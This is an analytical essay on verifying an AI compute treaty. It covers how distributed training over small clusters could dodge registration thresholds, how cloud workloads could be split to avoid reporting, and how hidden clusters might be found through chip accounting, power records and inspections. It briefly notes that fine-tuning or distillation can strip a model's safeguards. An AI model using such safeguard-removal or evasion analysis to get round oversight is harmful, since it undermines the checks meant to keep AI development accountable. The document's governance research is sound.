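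MIRI's draft requires registration for clusters larger than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 is far too slow to train a frontier model but fast enough to change an existing one. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning an open model with 72 billion parameters on 14.8 billion tokens to turn it into a chatbot. That takes about 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the 10²² FLOP at which the draft's reporting duty begins. On MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, 16 H100s could do it in under five days.

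Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) cite research showing that this can be easy and cheap with open weights, and they accept that compute monitoring won't prevent it. They considered the models of the time "arguably safe" and worried mainly about future ones. That is less reassuring now that OpenAI rates its latest model "Critical" for cybersecurity and open models seem to be months behind the frontier.

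Distillation lets a small developer copy abilities from a model whose weights are closed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that publishing their weights would put them beyond any one government's control. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since distillation also helps its competitors. The copier has to collect answers from the original model, so the original model's developer is more likely to notice than an inspector counting chips.

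Small clusters are also useful for research into better training methods. Sixteen H100s could train a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens in about two hours, or roughly 4,000 times a year. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, used models of about this size to test a system for training over the internet. They found that it worked even when some machines were ten times as powerful as others, but that training got worse when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the regular averaging of results. Such experiments can miss methods that only help in larger runs.

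Satellites and power meters are of little use against any of this. A halt like the one MIRI proposes would have to rely on reports from staff and on its restrictions on research. A milder agreement could require tests before a developer publishes a model's weights and otherwise leave small clusters alone.

### Why slow links hold training back

*Distributed training* means training one model on many separate groups of chips connected by slower links. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training on several clusters from community projects in which many contributors supply the hardware. Treaty inspectors would worry more about a government's own clusters, but most public evidence comes from community projects.

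In the simplest method, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every batch of data, the sites exchange their updates and average them, so that all the copies stay the same. Chips in an ordinary data centre do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Over the internet, the time for one exchange is roughly:

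exchange time = 2 × number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ link speed

Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). With 32-bit updates and an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, each exchange of updates would take about eight days, and the run needs some 235,000 exchanges.

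Engineers have found ways to send much less data between sites. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains by itself for up to 500 steps before it exchanges anything, with only a small loss of performance. Sites can also compress their updates by sending only the largest changes and using very few bits for each. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold, which together cut traffic about 4,400-fold. Each exchange took roughly 2 gigabytes per participant. Engineers can also split the model itself, so that a machine with little memory holds only a few layers.

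Training across scattered sites is less efficient because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result. A rich government could make up the difference by using more chips or training for longer.

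Reinforcement learning is easier to scatter because most of the work is generating attempts, and machines can do that with a slightly outdated copy of the model. In the INTELLECT-2 project, more than 800 machines helped improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The network generating the attempts used four times as much compute as the machines doing the training.

### The largest distributed runs

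These public projects trained models from scratch over the internet:

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s at 14 sites |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least eight Nvidia B200s per participant |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips |

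Lidin and colleagues say their run, which produced Covenant-72B, is the largest of this kind. The model scores slightly higher than Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B on a broad test of knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%) and lower on several other tests. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes the record in a press release, saying it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025. But the number of parameters alone doesn't determine how much compute a run used, and the company has only now promised to publish the weights and full results of a new version.

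Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest known runs of 2025, so distributed training is still far from the frontier. But a run just over twice as large would exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's ban. Covenant-72B's standard participants would each have been large enough to require registration, since they had eight B200s each. Going by the specifications of closely related chips, that is about 18 H100-equivalents, which is over MIRI's threshold of 16.

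Pluralis-8B is the better test of what hobbyists can do. Avraham and colleagues kept the run going for 40 days while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and they reached 63% of the efficiency of a centralised system. But the network typically processed 170,000 tokens a second, about as many as nine well-run H100s could process on MIRI's assumptions.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest distributed training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, distributed runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that distributed networks can collect enough hardware so soon. It uses two earlier projects to judge how large such networks might become. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The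 equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, enough to buy the AI hardware for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that distributed training at frontier scale is technically feasible but unlikely this decade.

This forecast is mostly about how many chips independent networks can attract, so it is less informative about a government that already owns the chips and wants to hide them. Large companies might also connect huge sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes an illustrative 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. Inspectors would already know about sites that large and would mainly need to check the links between them.

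### MIRI's simulator and its memory limit

The draft treaty forbids linking small clusters for joint work, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) acknowledges that an owner could still deny that any one site was part of a network. The full study, Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, followed in May 2026.

Rahman built a simulator from the results of published experiments. It starts with the total compute at all sites and multiplies it by the share that remains useful after several losses:

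useful compute = total compute × loss from infrequent exchanges × loss from compressed updates × loss from averaging many copies

Each loss is a factor between 0 and 1, with a fourth factor if the model is split between sites. The last factor shown usually matters most, ranging from 0.15 to 0.90. The simulator then makes a further deduction for model size, because a small site has too little memory for a large model and the developer may have to train a smaller one on far more data than is efficient.

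The main scenario allows each site no more than 16 H100-equivalents and an internet connection of 100 megabits a second. Training lasts up to 740 days, on the assumption that a treaty has slowed progress enough for such a long run to be worthwhile. The cheapest arrangements that reach each size are:

| Useful compute | Sites | Hardware cost | Centralised compute for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
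| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's ban) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California's threshold) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The first row is less alarming than it looks, because a single cluster of 16 H100s could reach the ban's threshold in about two years, and two would get there sooner. At the other end of the table, spending $3.8 billion would produce a model only about as good as an efficient run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Rahman considers this adjustment too harsh for models trained on moderately more data than is optimal, but here the excess is 51-fold. The paper's conclusion that scattered sites could match current frontier models therefore looks too strong.

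The simulator also extrapolates a long way from the experiments behind its main efficiency estimates. Those experiments used at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, while some scenarios have up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B provided a partial check. It achieved far better compression than the 16-fold the simulator originally assumed, so Rahman raised the assumption to 150-fold. The original version had made evasion look too hard in that respect, but Covenant-72B can't independently test the revised version because it prompted the revision. The code is public, so other researchers can try their own assumptions.

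Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay below the original threshold while holding three times as much memory, and train a larger model. MIRI's solution is to require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its chips are slow. According to the April post, the new limit nearly doubles an evader's cost and requires five times as many sites. The full paper also gives the fivefold figure, for a model of equal quality, but estimates that the cost rises by roughly 50% for a 10²⁵ FLOP model.

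The limit helps most in the middle of the table. It would not raise the cost of the cheapest arrangements for 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, which already comply with it.

### Finding the scattered sites

More sites mean more deliveries, technicians and landlords, any of which could expose the network. If each site has an independent 1% chance of exposure in a year, the chance that at least one is exposed within two years is about 4% for two sites, 50% for 34 and 97% for 170. The added risk of exposure with 170 sites instead of 34 may therefore matter more than the extra cost, at least if one discovery leads inspectors to the rest.

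Rahman rates possible countermeasures separately against private groups and governments:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
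| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These are one researcher's judgements rather than measurements, but the reasons are plausible. Most internet traffic is encrypted, and a small training site need not send more data than an ordinary household. Buying hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips is much harder to conceal, especially for a private company whose banks and suppliers keep records. Scattered training wastes compute and so needs more chips in total, which makes a register particularly useful. The register is weaker for older hardware, because manufacturers often can't add location checks after sale.

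Whistleblower rewards could start sooner. The American securities regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty, and the US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling. Rahman gives these programmes a low rating for use against governments because one country's scheme can't easily reach people working on another government's secret project.

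If inspectors find one site, they should trace its suppliers and connections first, then visit all the suspected sites at the same time. Raiding only the first site would give the operator time to clear the others, and with newer training methods, training can continue when a site drops out.

### Workloads divided among cloud companies

Dividing a computing job so that every part stays below a reporting threshold is called *compute structuring*, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. Seferis and Fist propose to detect it with records that cloud companies mostly keep already. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, that each company checks its customers' identities, and that all of them report large jobs to a central body. The method has three steps:

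1. Each company compares a job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines with set limits. If all three are over the limit, it classifies the job as training. If only one or two are, it classifies the job as possible training.
2. The central body adds up each customer's suspicious jobs across all the companies. It combines jobs that follow one another, as well as simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data.
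3. If the combined compute or speed is over the legal threshold, inspectors investigate.

Seferis and Fist suggest examining individual jobs from 10²⁴ FLOP to enforce a law that applies above 10²⁶. If a customer split a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP into six equal jobs, each would use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so all six would be flagged and their total would trigger an investigation. Adding fake activity wouldn't help, because it can't reduce the number of operations the real training needs.

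Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, but they base this on reasoning rather than an experiment. They note that public records of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training, so nobody can yet say how many innocent customers the method would flag. The calculation also depends on knowing when several accounts have the same real owner, and it would miss chips that a government owns and operates itself.

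The method could fail if simultaneous jobs needed to exchange almost no data. Seferis and Fist expected even a thousandfold cut in traffic to leave a visible pattern, but the experiments they knew of at the time used models with up to 1 billion parameters on four servers. Covenant-72B has since gone well beyond those experiments. A cloud company could easily measure a 2-gigabyte transfer, but many ordinary customers send files that large, so the central body would have to set a low limit and accept more false alarms.

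The method's speed limit is meant to make an undetected run take at least three or four years, by which time the frontier should have moved on. But under a halt the frontier would move slowly, if at all, and a forbidden model might still be valuable after three years. MIRI's lower limits would also mean examining many more jobs, because keeping the same hundredfold margin below a 10²⁴ FLOP ban would bring in every job above 10²² FLOP, an amount of computation that 16 H100s can finish in about a week.

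### What small users would have to do

Lowering the registration threshold, the most obvious remedy, would mostly affect honest owners. Rahman expects the memory limit to exempt research workstations and standard eight-chip servers with 640 gigabytes of memory. But a server with eight B200s has about 1,500 gigabytes and exceeds both of MIRI's limits, so a university department that bought one would have to register it and accept monitoring. Lowering the threshold to eight H100-equivalents would also cover the older 640-gigabyte servers, but an evader could respond by using twice as many sites.

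Tracking sales puts most of the work on manufacturers and dealers. A laboratory would only have to confirm a serial number when it bought or sold a chip. Tracking is probably the best remedy relative to the burden it imposes, although it does little about chips sold before it began.

Counting all of an owner's chips together, as Baker and colleagues propose for large-scale activity, would reveal when someone was buying many small clusters. It could also make universities look more dangerous than they are. Forty laboratories with four H100s each have 160 chips in total, even if the laboratories never work on the same model. The university could file one yearly return listing how many chips it has and where they are, and inspectors could ask for more only if the machines began working together. An evader might still use front companies, so the return would need to name the real owners.

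Random visits impose nothing on most owners in most years. But even one visit could disrupt a small firm's work for a day and bring strangers near its commercial secrets, so inspectors should start by counting chips and ask for files only if something doesn't match.

A treaty could exempt hobbyists for now. Consumer chips rarely have high-bandwidth memory, and the network of hundreds of machines that trained Pluralis-8B did the work of a few servers. The treaty could cover the organisers of such a network once its combined capacity passed the registration threshold, without requiring anything from people who own one or two gaming cards.

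### Do small clusters matter if the frontier is so far ahead?

Ignoring small clusters is easiest to justify when the aim is to supervise the most capable models. Frontier companies can afford data centres that train more efficiently than scattered sites, and, as Epoch AI points out, they have little reason to train over the internet instead. Someone who evaded inspection by using small clusters would probably end up with a model well behind the best available. Inspectors with a limited budget would learn more at the largest sites.

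Better algorithms would eventually bring today's dangerous abilities within reach of small clusters. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a run the size of Covenant-72B could match the largest runs of 2025 in a little over six years. If it falls tenfold a year, that would take three years. Distributed runs are also growing 20-fold a year. If that growth continued while the compute needed fell threefold a year, they would match the largest 2025 runs in less than two years. Epoch AI thinks the growth in distributed runs could last three to six years, so this shortest estimate is possible, though it ignores the efficiency lost in distributing a larger run.

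*Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post introducing *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police. As algorithms improved, a halt would have to keep lowering its training limit towards that point, but an agreement to test each year's leading models could stay well above it.

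## How can inspectors confirm that a country hides no large cluster?

An agreement that ignores small clusters still has to deal with large hidden ones. Inspectors can never prove that a country has no hidden cluster, because there will always be a building they haven't entered. But they can search in ways that would probably expose a cluster if there were one, and each such search that finds nothing makes a hidden cluster less likely. *Verification of absence* means gathering enough of this evidence to conclude that a country has no undeclared cluster.

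### What it means to search and find nothing

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a failed search should count:

chance that a cluster exists = (*p* × *m*) ÷ (*p* × *m* + 1 − *p*)

*p* is the chance before the search, and *m* is the chance that the search would miss a real cluster. The formula assumes that inspectors follow up every false alarm until they explain it.

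Suppose inspectors are looking for a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts, and start with a 10% chance that each of two countries has one. The small country uses 300 megawatts on average, and only 40 of its electricity customers use more than 5 megawatts. The large country uses 300,000 megawatts and has thousands of such customers. With invented but plausible detection rates, four searches that find nothing have these effects:

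| Search | Would find the cluster (small country) | Chance one exists afterwards | Would find the cluster (large country) | Chance one exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 10% | | 10% |
| Chip sales and customs records | 60% | 4.3% | 40% | 6.3% |
| Electricity records, with visits to big users | 90% | 0.4% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Satellite and thermal images | 70% | 0.1% | 50% | 2.3% |
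| Staff reports and interviews | 40% | 0.08% | 40% | 1.4% |

The small country is easier to check mainly because the electricity search works better there. A 10-megawatt cluster would be about 3% of its demand, and inspectors could visit all 40 big electricity users within a few weeks. In the large country, the cluster would be 0.003% of demand, and many innocent businesses, such as cryptocurrency mines, use power in the same steady way. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a US government count of 137 such mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts.

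Multiplying the odds like this is valid only if the searches fail independently. A government that put its cluster inside a steelworks with its own power station could defeat both the electricity and satellite searches. Without those two, the final chance that the large country hides a cluster would be 3.8% instead of 1.4%. If the starting figure were 30%, a 5.1% chance would remain even after all four searches. Inspectors can't derive the starting figure from data, so it depends on state-level judgement, and rival governments will disagree about it.

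A search that finds no small cluster only slightly lowers the probability that a country is hiding one. If sales records and staff reports each had a 10% chance of exposing a 100-chip cluster, and the other two searches had no chance, finding nothing would lower the probability for the large country from 10% to about 8%.

### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Most searches look for a building. A *chip balance* looks for missing chips, wherever they are:

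unaccounted for = produced − located − destroyed

*How to Catch a GPU* uses public figures from Epoch AI. The paper calls the units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents, because its total matches the 20 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also takes from Epoch AI.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Produced worldwide | 20.2 million |
| Traced to a known owner | 15.7 million |
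| Attributed to China | 1.12 million |
| Smaller or unknown owners elsewhere | 3.36 million |
| In data centres that Epoch AI has mapped (part of the total above) | About 3 million |
| Destroyed | No figure |

According to the paper, researchers could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could then have at most about a million chips, but that is still ten times the size of a 100,000-chip site.

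Inspectors can also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. If they counted only the chips in mapped data centres as located, about 17 million would be unaccounted for. Under a treaty, inspectors would locate most of these quickly, because a few American companies own most of the chips and could file registers for inspectors to check.

The rest of the gap would be much harder to close. An error of 1% in the world total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two clusters of 100,000. To rule out even one such cluster from the balance alone, inspectors would need a total error below 0.5%, or below 0.05% for a cluster of 10,000. Worn-out chips could easily cause a larger error. If 2% of all chips had failed and nobody had certified their destruction, the balance would be short by about 400,000.

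Smuggling shows how large the error is in practice. The median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The low end of its 90% interval (290,000) would fill about three clusters of 100,000, and the high end (1.6 million) would fill 16. Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways and blended the results:

- **Chips leaving legal channels.** Indictments and news reports describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI allows for false allegations and assumes that about a quarter of all diversion has come to light, though the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. This gives a median of 530,000.
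- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplies the estimated number of dealers by the amount each one sells and adds something for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000.

The assumed share of a quarter is an educated guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, at 452,000, but such figures are fragile. Its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in servers. According to the indictment, the front company that bought them didn't have the capacity to store or use that many. An inspectorate could look for the same warning sign by comparing each buyer's purchases with its floor space and power supply.

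Comparing the chips acquired with the chips found is much easier for one company than for the world. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 have the computing power of roughly 111,000 H100s. This gap gives an inspector a reason to question the company, though it doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the chips went to China.

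Customs data help show which country the missing chips may have entered, as the mismatch in Malaysian server trade did, but they don't cover chips that a country makes for itself. ChinaTalk estimates China's domestic production at 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million, so inspectors would need records from Chinese factories as well as foreign ones.

New chips should be easier to account for than old ones. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one company makes the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* considers a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible at present. If inspectors could track every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for unregistered chips only once, when the agreement began.

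An amnesty could make that first search easier. Selling smuggled chips isn't illegal within China, so their owners may have more to fear from American export controls than from their own government. A treaty could rule out penalties for chips declared in the first register. The American government might dislike rewarding smugglers, but it would learn where several hundred thousand H100-equivalents were.

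### What a search can find at each size

In an appendix to MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues rate the methods that one country could use to check another. These ratings are the team's judgements, not measurements:

| Method | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Physical inspection | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
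| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Staff interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | No |
| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | No | No |
| Black-market monitoring | No | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

Physical inspection gets a high rating for clusters of every size because anyone inside a data centre can recognise it at once. But inspectors have to know which building to enter, and finding it is the hard part when the cluster has only 100 chips.

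Images are less useful for finding smaller clusters because the cooling equipment looks more ordinary. *How to Catch a GPU* describes how clusters of different sizes would look from outside. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers, although the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building is suspicious. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, with ordinary air-conditioning units outside.

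The paper also cites a small test, from 2025, of Joshua Clymer's classifier for spotting data centres. It detected every one above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to establish exactly where detection fails, and there is no sign that anyone had tried to disguise these sites.

Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one in a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists finds satellite images good for following construction at known sites but poorly suited to finding unknown ones. Epoch AI, which maps large data centres, expects some to be too obscure to find, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. It also says that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. A 100-megawatt site could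 hold more than 75,000 H100s.

A government could remove many of the usual signs of a data centre. Data centres in hot countries often have their substations indoors, and most water-cooled chillers are indoors already. The power supply is harder to hide, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts. Scher and colleagues point out that even burying the power lines would involve construction work visible from space. They suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter, in case a government has converted one into a data centre. But Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a determined government might not need the grid.

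Aerial photographs show more detail. In April 2025, photographs from a plane revealed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, which had permits for 15. But a plane needs permission to enter a country's airspace, and a treaty would have to guarantee that permission.

After weighing these methods, *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them. It can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although it says the largest would be difficult to conceal. For a treaty, that seems a fairer summary than MIRI's ratings, because the worry is a government that is trying to hide its clusters.

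Large clusters will probably become harder to detect as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing power per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. If images can reliably reveal only clusters that draw at least 10 megawatts, the largest cluster below that threshold would grow from 10,000 H100-equivalents to about 41,000 with chips three years more advanced.

An agreement on safety tests could tolerate this for a while, because a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would take 19 months to match the largest training runs of 2025. MIRI's halt could not tolerate it, because a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could break the halt's training ban in 12 days, and images and electricity records would probably not reveal it. To confirm that a country hides no cluster smaller than about 10,000 chips, inspectors have to rely on sales records and people.

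Inspectors can use challenge inspections to settle the remaining cases. Each inspection can clear only one building, so inspectors should choose buildings where several weaker signs, such as an unexplained power connection and a shipment with no clear destination, together suggest a hidden cluster. If a government refuses entry, inspectors should treat the building as unsearched, and the refusal should count as a violation.

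### How long could a cluster stay hidden?

Public estimates focus more on how large a secret project could be than on how long it could last. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence until 2040. In the discussion of a companion piece, *Additional research for Plan A*, participants cite a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before accounting for the chance of detection. That would be about 7% of the chips in the balance above, though the scenario extends to years when the world should have many more.

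A simple model gives a rough idea of the duration. If a project has the same chance of exposure each year:

chance of staying hidden = (1 − yearly chance of exposure)*ᵗ*

where *t* is the project's length in years. The Federation of American Scientists says that most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation. On MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, 100,000 H100s would then need 58 days to match the largest training runs of 2025. If construction took two years and the yearly chance of exposure was 50%, the project would have a 22% chance of finishing unnoticed. At 80% a year, it would have a 3% chance.

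Nearly all of that risk comes during construction. Once the chips were running, a project with a 50% yearly chance of exposure would have a 90% chance of completing its 58-day run. A government that already had an empty industrial building and a stock of unregistered chips could avoid most of that risk. This supports MIRI's advice that countries begin tracking chips and gathering intelligence before the agreement takes effect.

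### A lighter regime for countries with few chips

Most countries have no large clusters, and inspecting them all closely would waste the inspectorate's time. A light regime could ask each of them for:

- A yearly declaration that it has no cluster above the declaration threshold.
- A report of all AI chips that enter or leave the country, which inspectors can compare with the exporters' reports.
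- Early notice of any planned data centre or power connection large enough for such a cluster.
- A standing right for inspectors to visit at short notice without evidence of a violation.

The IAEA tried something similar with its *small quantities protocol*, introduced in the 1970s, which let countries with very little nuclear material suspend most safeguards procedures. Under the original version, a country didn't have to supply an initial inventory, and inspectors had no practical way to check that it still qualified. It also didn't have to tell the agency about a new plant until six months before nuclear material arrived there.

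In 2005 the IAEA's board decided this arrangement was a weakness in the safeguards system. The revised protocol requires an initial inventory and early notice of new plants, restores the agency's right to inspect, and excludes any country that has a nuclear facility or plans one. But each country with the old version had to agree to the change, and some took many years. An AI treaty should therefore include the right of access from the start.

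Random visits need not take much of inspectors' time. If 120 countries were in the light regime and inspectors made 24 random visits a year, each country would have a 20% chance of a visit in any year. The OPCW's inspections of its lowest-risk plants take eight inspector-days on average. At that rate, the 24 visits would take 192 inspector-days, less than a tenth of the OPCW's total for industry inspections in 2024.

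A country should leave the light regime when it approves a large data centre, rather than when the chips arrive, so that inspectors can study the site during construction, when this is easiest. The regime also needs a fairly high declaration threshold. Under MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, one university server with eight B200 chips would disqualify a whole country. With a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents, most countries could probably use the regime.

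### Who answers for foreign-owned and rented chips?

A country can have no chips of its own and still use a large cluster abroad, or host a large cluster that it doesn't control. To find out how common the second case is, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. They looked at who operates each one, meaning who runs the site or provides its cloud services:

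| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company, neither American nor Chinese | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies therefore run relatively few foreign data centres, but these include many of the most expensive. The figures are approximate. Richardson and colleagues use investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, their data end in the third quarter of 2024, and they warn that Chinese operators are probably underrepresented. The last row may matter most for a treaty, because inspectors can't ask an operator for records if they don't know who it is.

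Remote rental is even harder to measure. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range: 1.8 million to 4.8 million). About 1 million of these are abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies use them over the internet. American export controls generally allow this, so Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves it out. Inspectors who counted only chips inside China would miss more than a third of ChinaTalk's total.

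Chinese companies might not be able to use the foreign chips for large training runs, because the million H100-equivalents are spread over many sites. ChinaTalk instead cites the delay in sending data over long distances, which is a weak reason, as one of its readers objected. During training, chips mainly exchange data with other chips in the same building, and a developer in Beijing only has to send instructions and collect the results.

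Inspectors could seek information from three governments, but none of them can supply everything:

| Government | What it can provide | What inspectors would miss if they asked nobody else |
|---|---|---|
| The host's | Entry to the building, electricity and import records | Who is renting the chips, and why |
| The operator's | Chip inventories, job logs and customers' names | Sites whose operators come from countries outside the treaty |
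| The user's | Training code and staff to interview | Rentals that the developer doesn't report |

The country where a data centre is located should have the main duty to declare it and admit inspectors, because that country controls the territory. If Teska rents out a 97,000-chip data centre, Teska has to register it even if an American company runs it and a Norvian company uses it. This also keeps it simple to check that a country hides no large cluster, since every building is in exactly one country.

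The operator should report every customer that rents more computing capacity than the declaration threshold, and name the customer's real owner. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. ChinaTalk wants the American government to require such reports, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. A treaty could instead require operators to send the reports to the inspectorate, which Chinese customers might find more acceptable.

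The user would then file its own report of the same rental. If a Norvian developer reported 5,000 chips and the Teskan site's operator reported 50,000, inspectors would know to investigate without searching any building. But if the developer and operator agreed to report the same false number, their reports would match, so inspectors would still need to visit the site.

The operator's nationality matters most when the host country has not joined the treaty. Richardson and colleagues point out that the United States and China both have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad. If both joined the treaty, they could require their companies to file registers for data centres anywhere. That would cover many expensive sites in non-member countries, but inspectors would still need the host's permission to enter the building and count the chips.

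## What would the heaviest inspections expose, and can that be limited?

Inspectors can check what a data centre's chips are doing only by learning something about the work, and much of that work is secret. A country has to reveal enough to prove that it complies, but each extra detail may help a rival. Harack and colleagues call this the *transparency-security tradeoff*. The problem has blocked agreements before. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that such inspections created opportunities for espionage. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive checks.

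### Which secrets each level exposes

On the ladder of inspection levels, which runs from a nil return (level 1) to a shutdown (level 7), inspectors could begin to learn these secrets at these points:

| Secret | First exposed at | How |
|---|---|---|
| The site's value as a target | Level 2, register | The register gives its location and number of chips |
| Military workloads | Level 3, workload records | Job logs show when a military uses the chips, and how heavily |
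| Hardware weaknesses | Level 4, visits | Inspectors see the cabling, cooling, power supply and guards |
| Customer data | Level 5, instruments | Re-running a model's answers requires the users' questions |
| Model weights | Level 5, instruments | Re-running training requires copies of the model |
| Training methods | Level 5 in part, level 6 in full | Re-runs use some of the code and data, and prior approval requires all of it |

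A shutdown reveals less than level 5 or 6, because there is no work to inspect.

Stolen weights do the most immediate harm. A model with a trillion parameters at eight bits each takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a thief with enough chips could run it the same day. Training methods take longer to exploit but are easier to carry, because an inspector can remember them. Harack and colleagues note that engineers can't wipe an inspector's memory as they can a computer's.

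The register is also sensitive because it would show a rival where the chips are. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in MIRI's draft gathering chips in known places, because governments could more easily disable them if a country broke the agreement. The host country's military would see that as a weakness, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that data centres will attract more attention from adversaries. Under the 1991 START I nuclear treaty, the site coordinates that the parties exchanged were classified. An AI treaty could do the same, which would hide the register from outsiders but not from the main rival.

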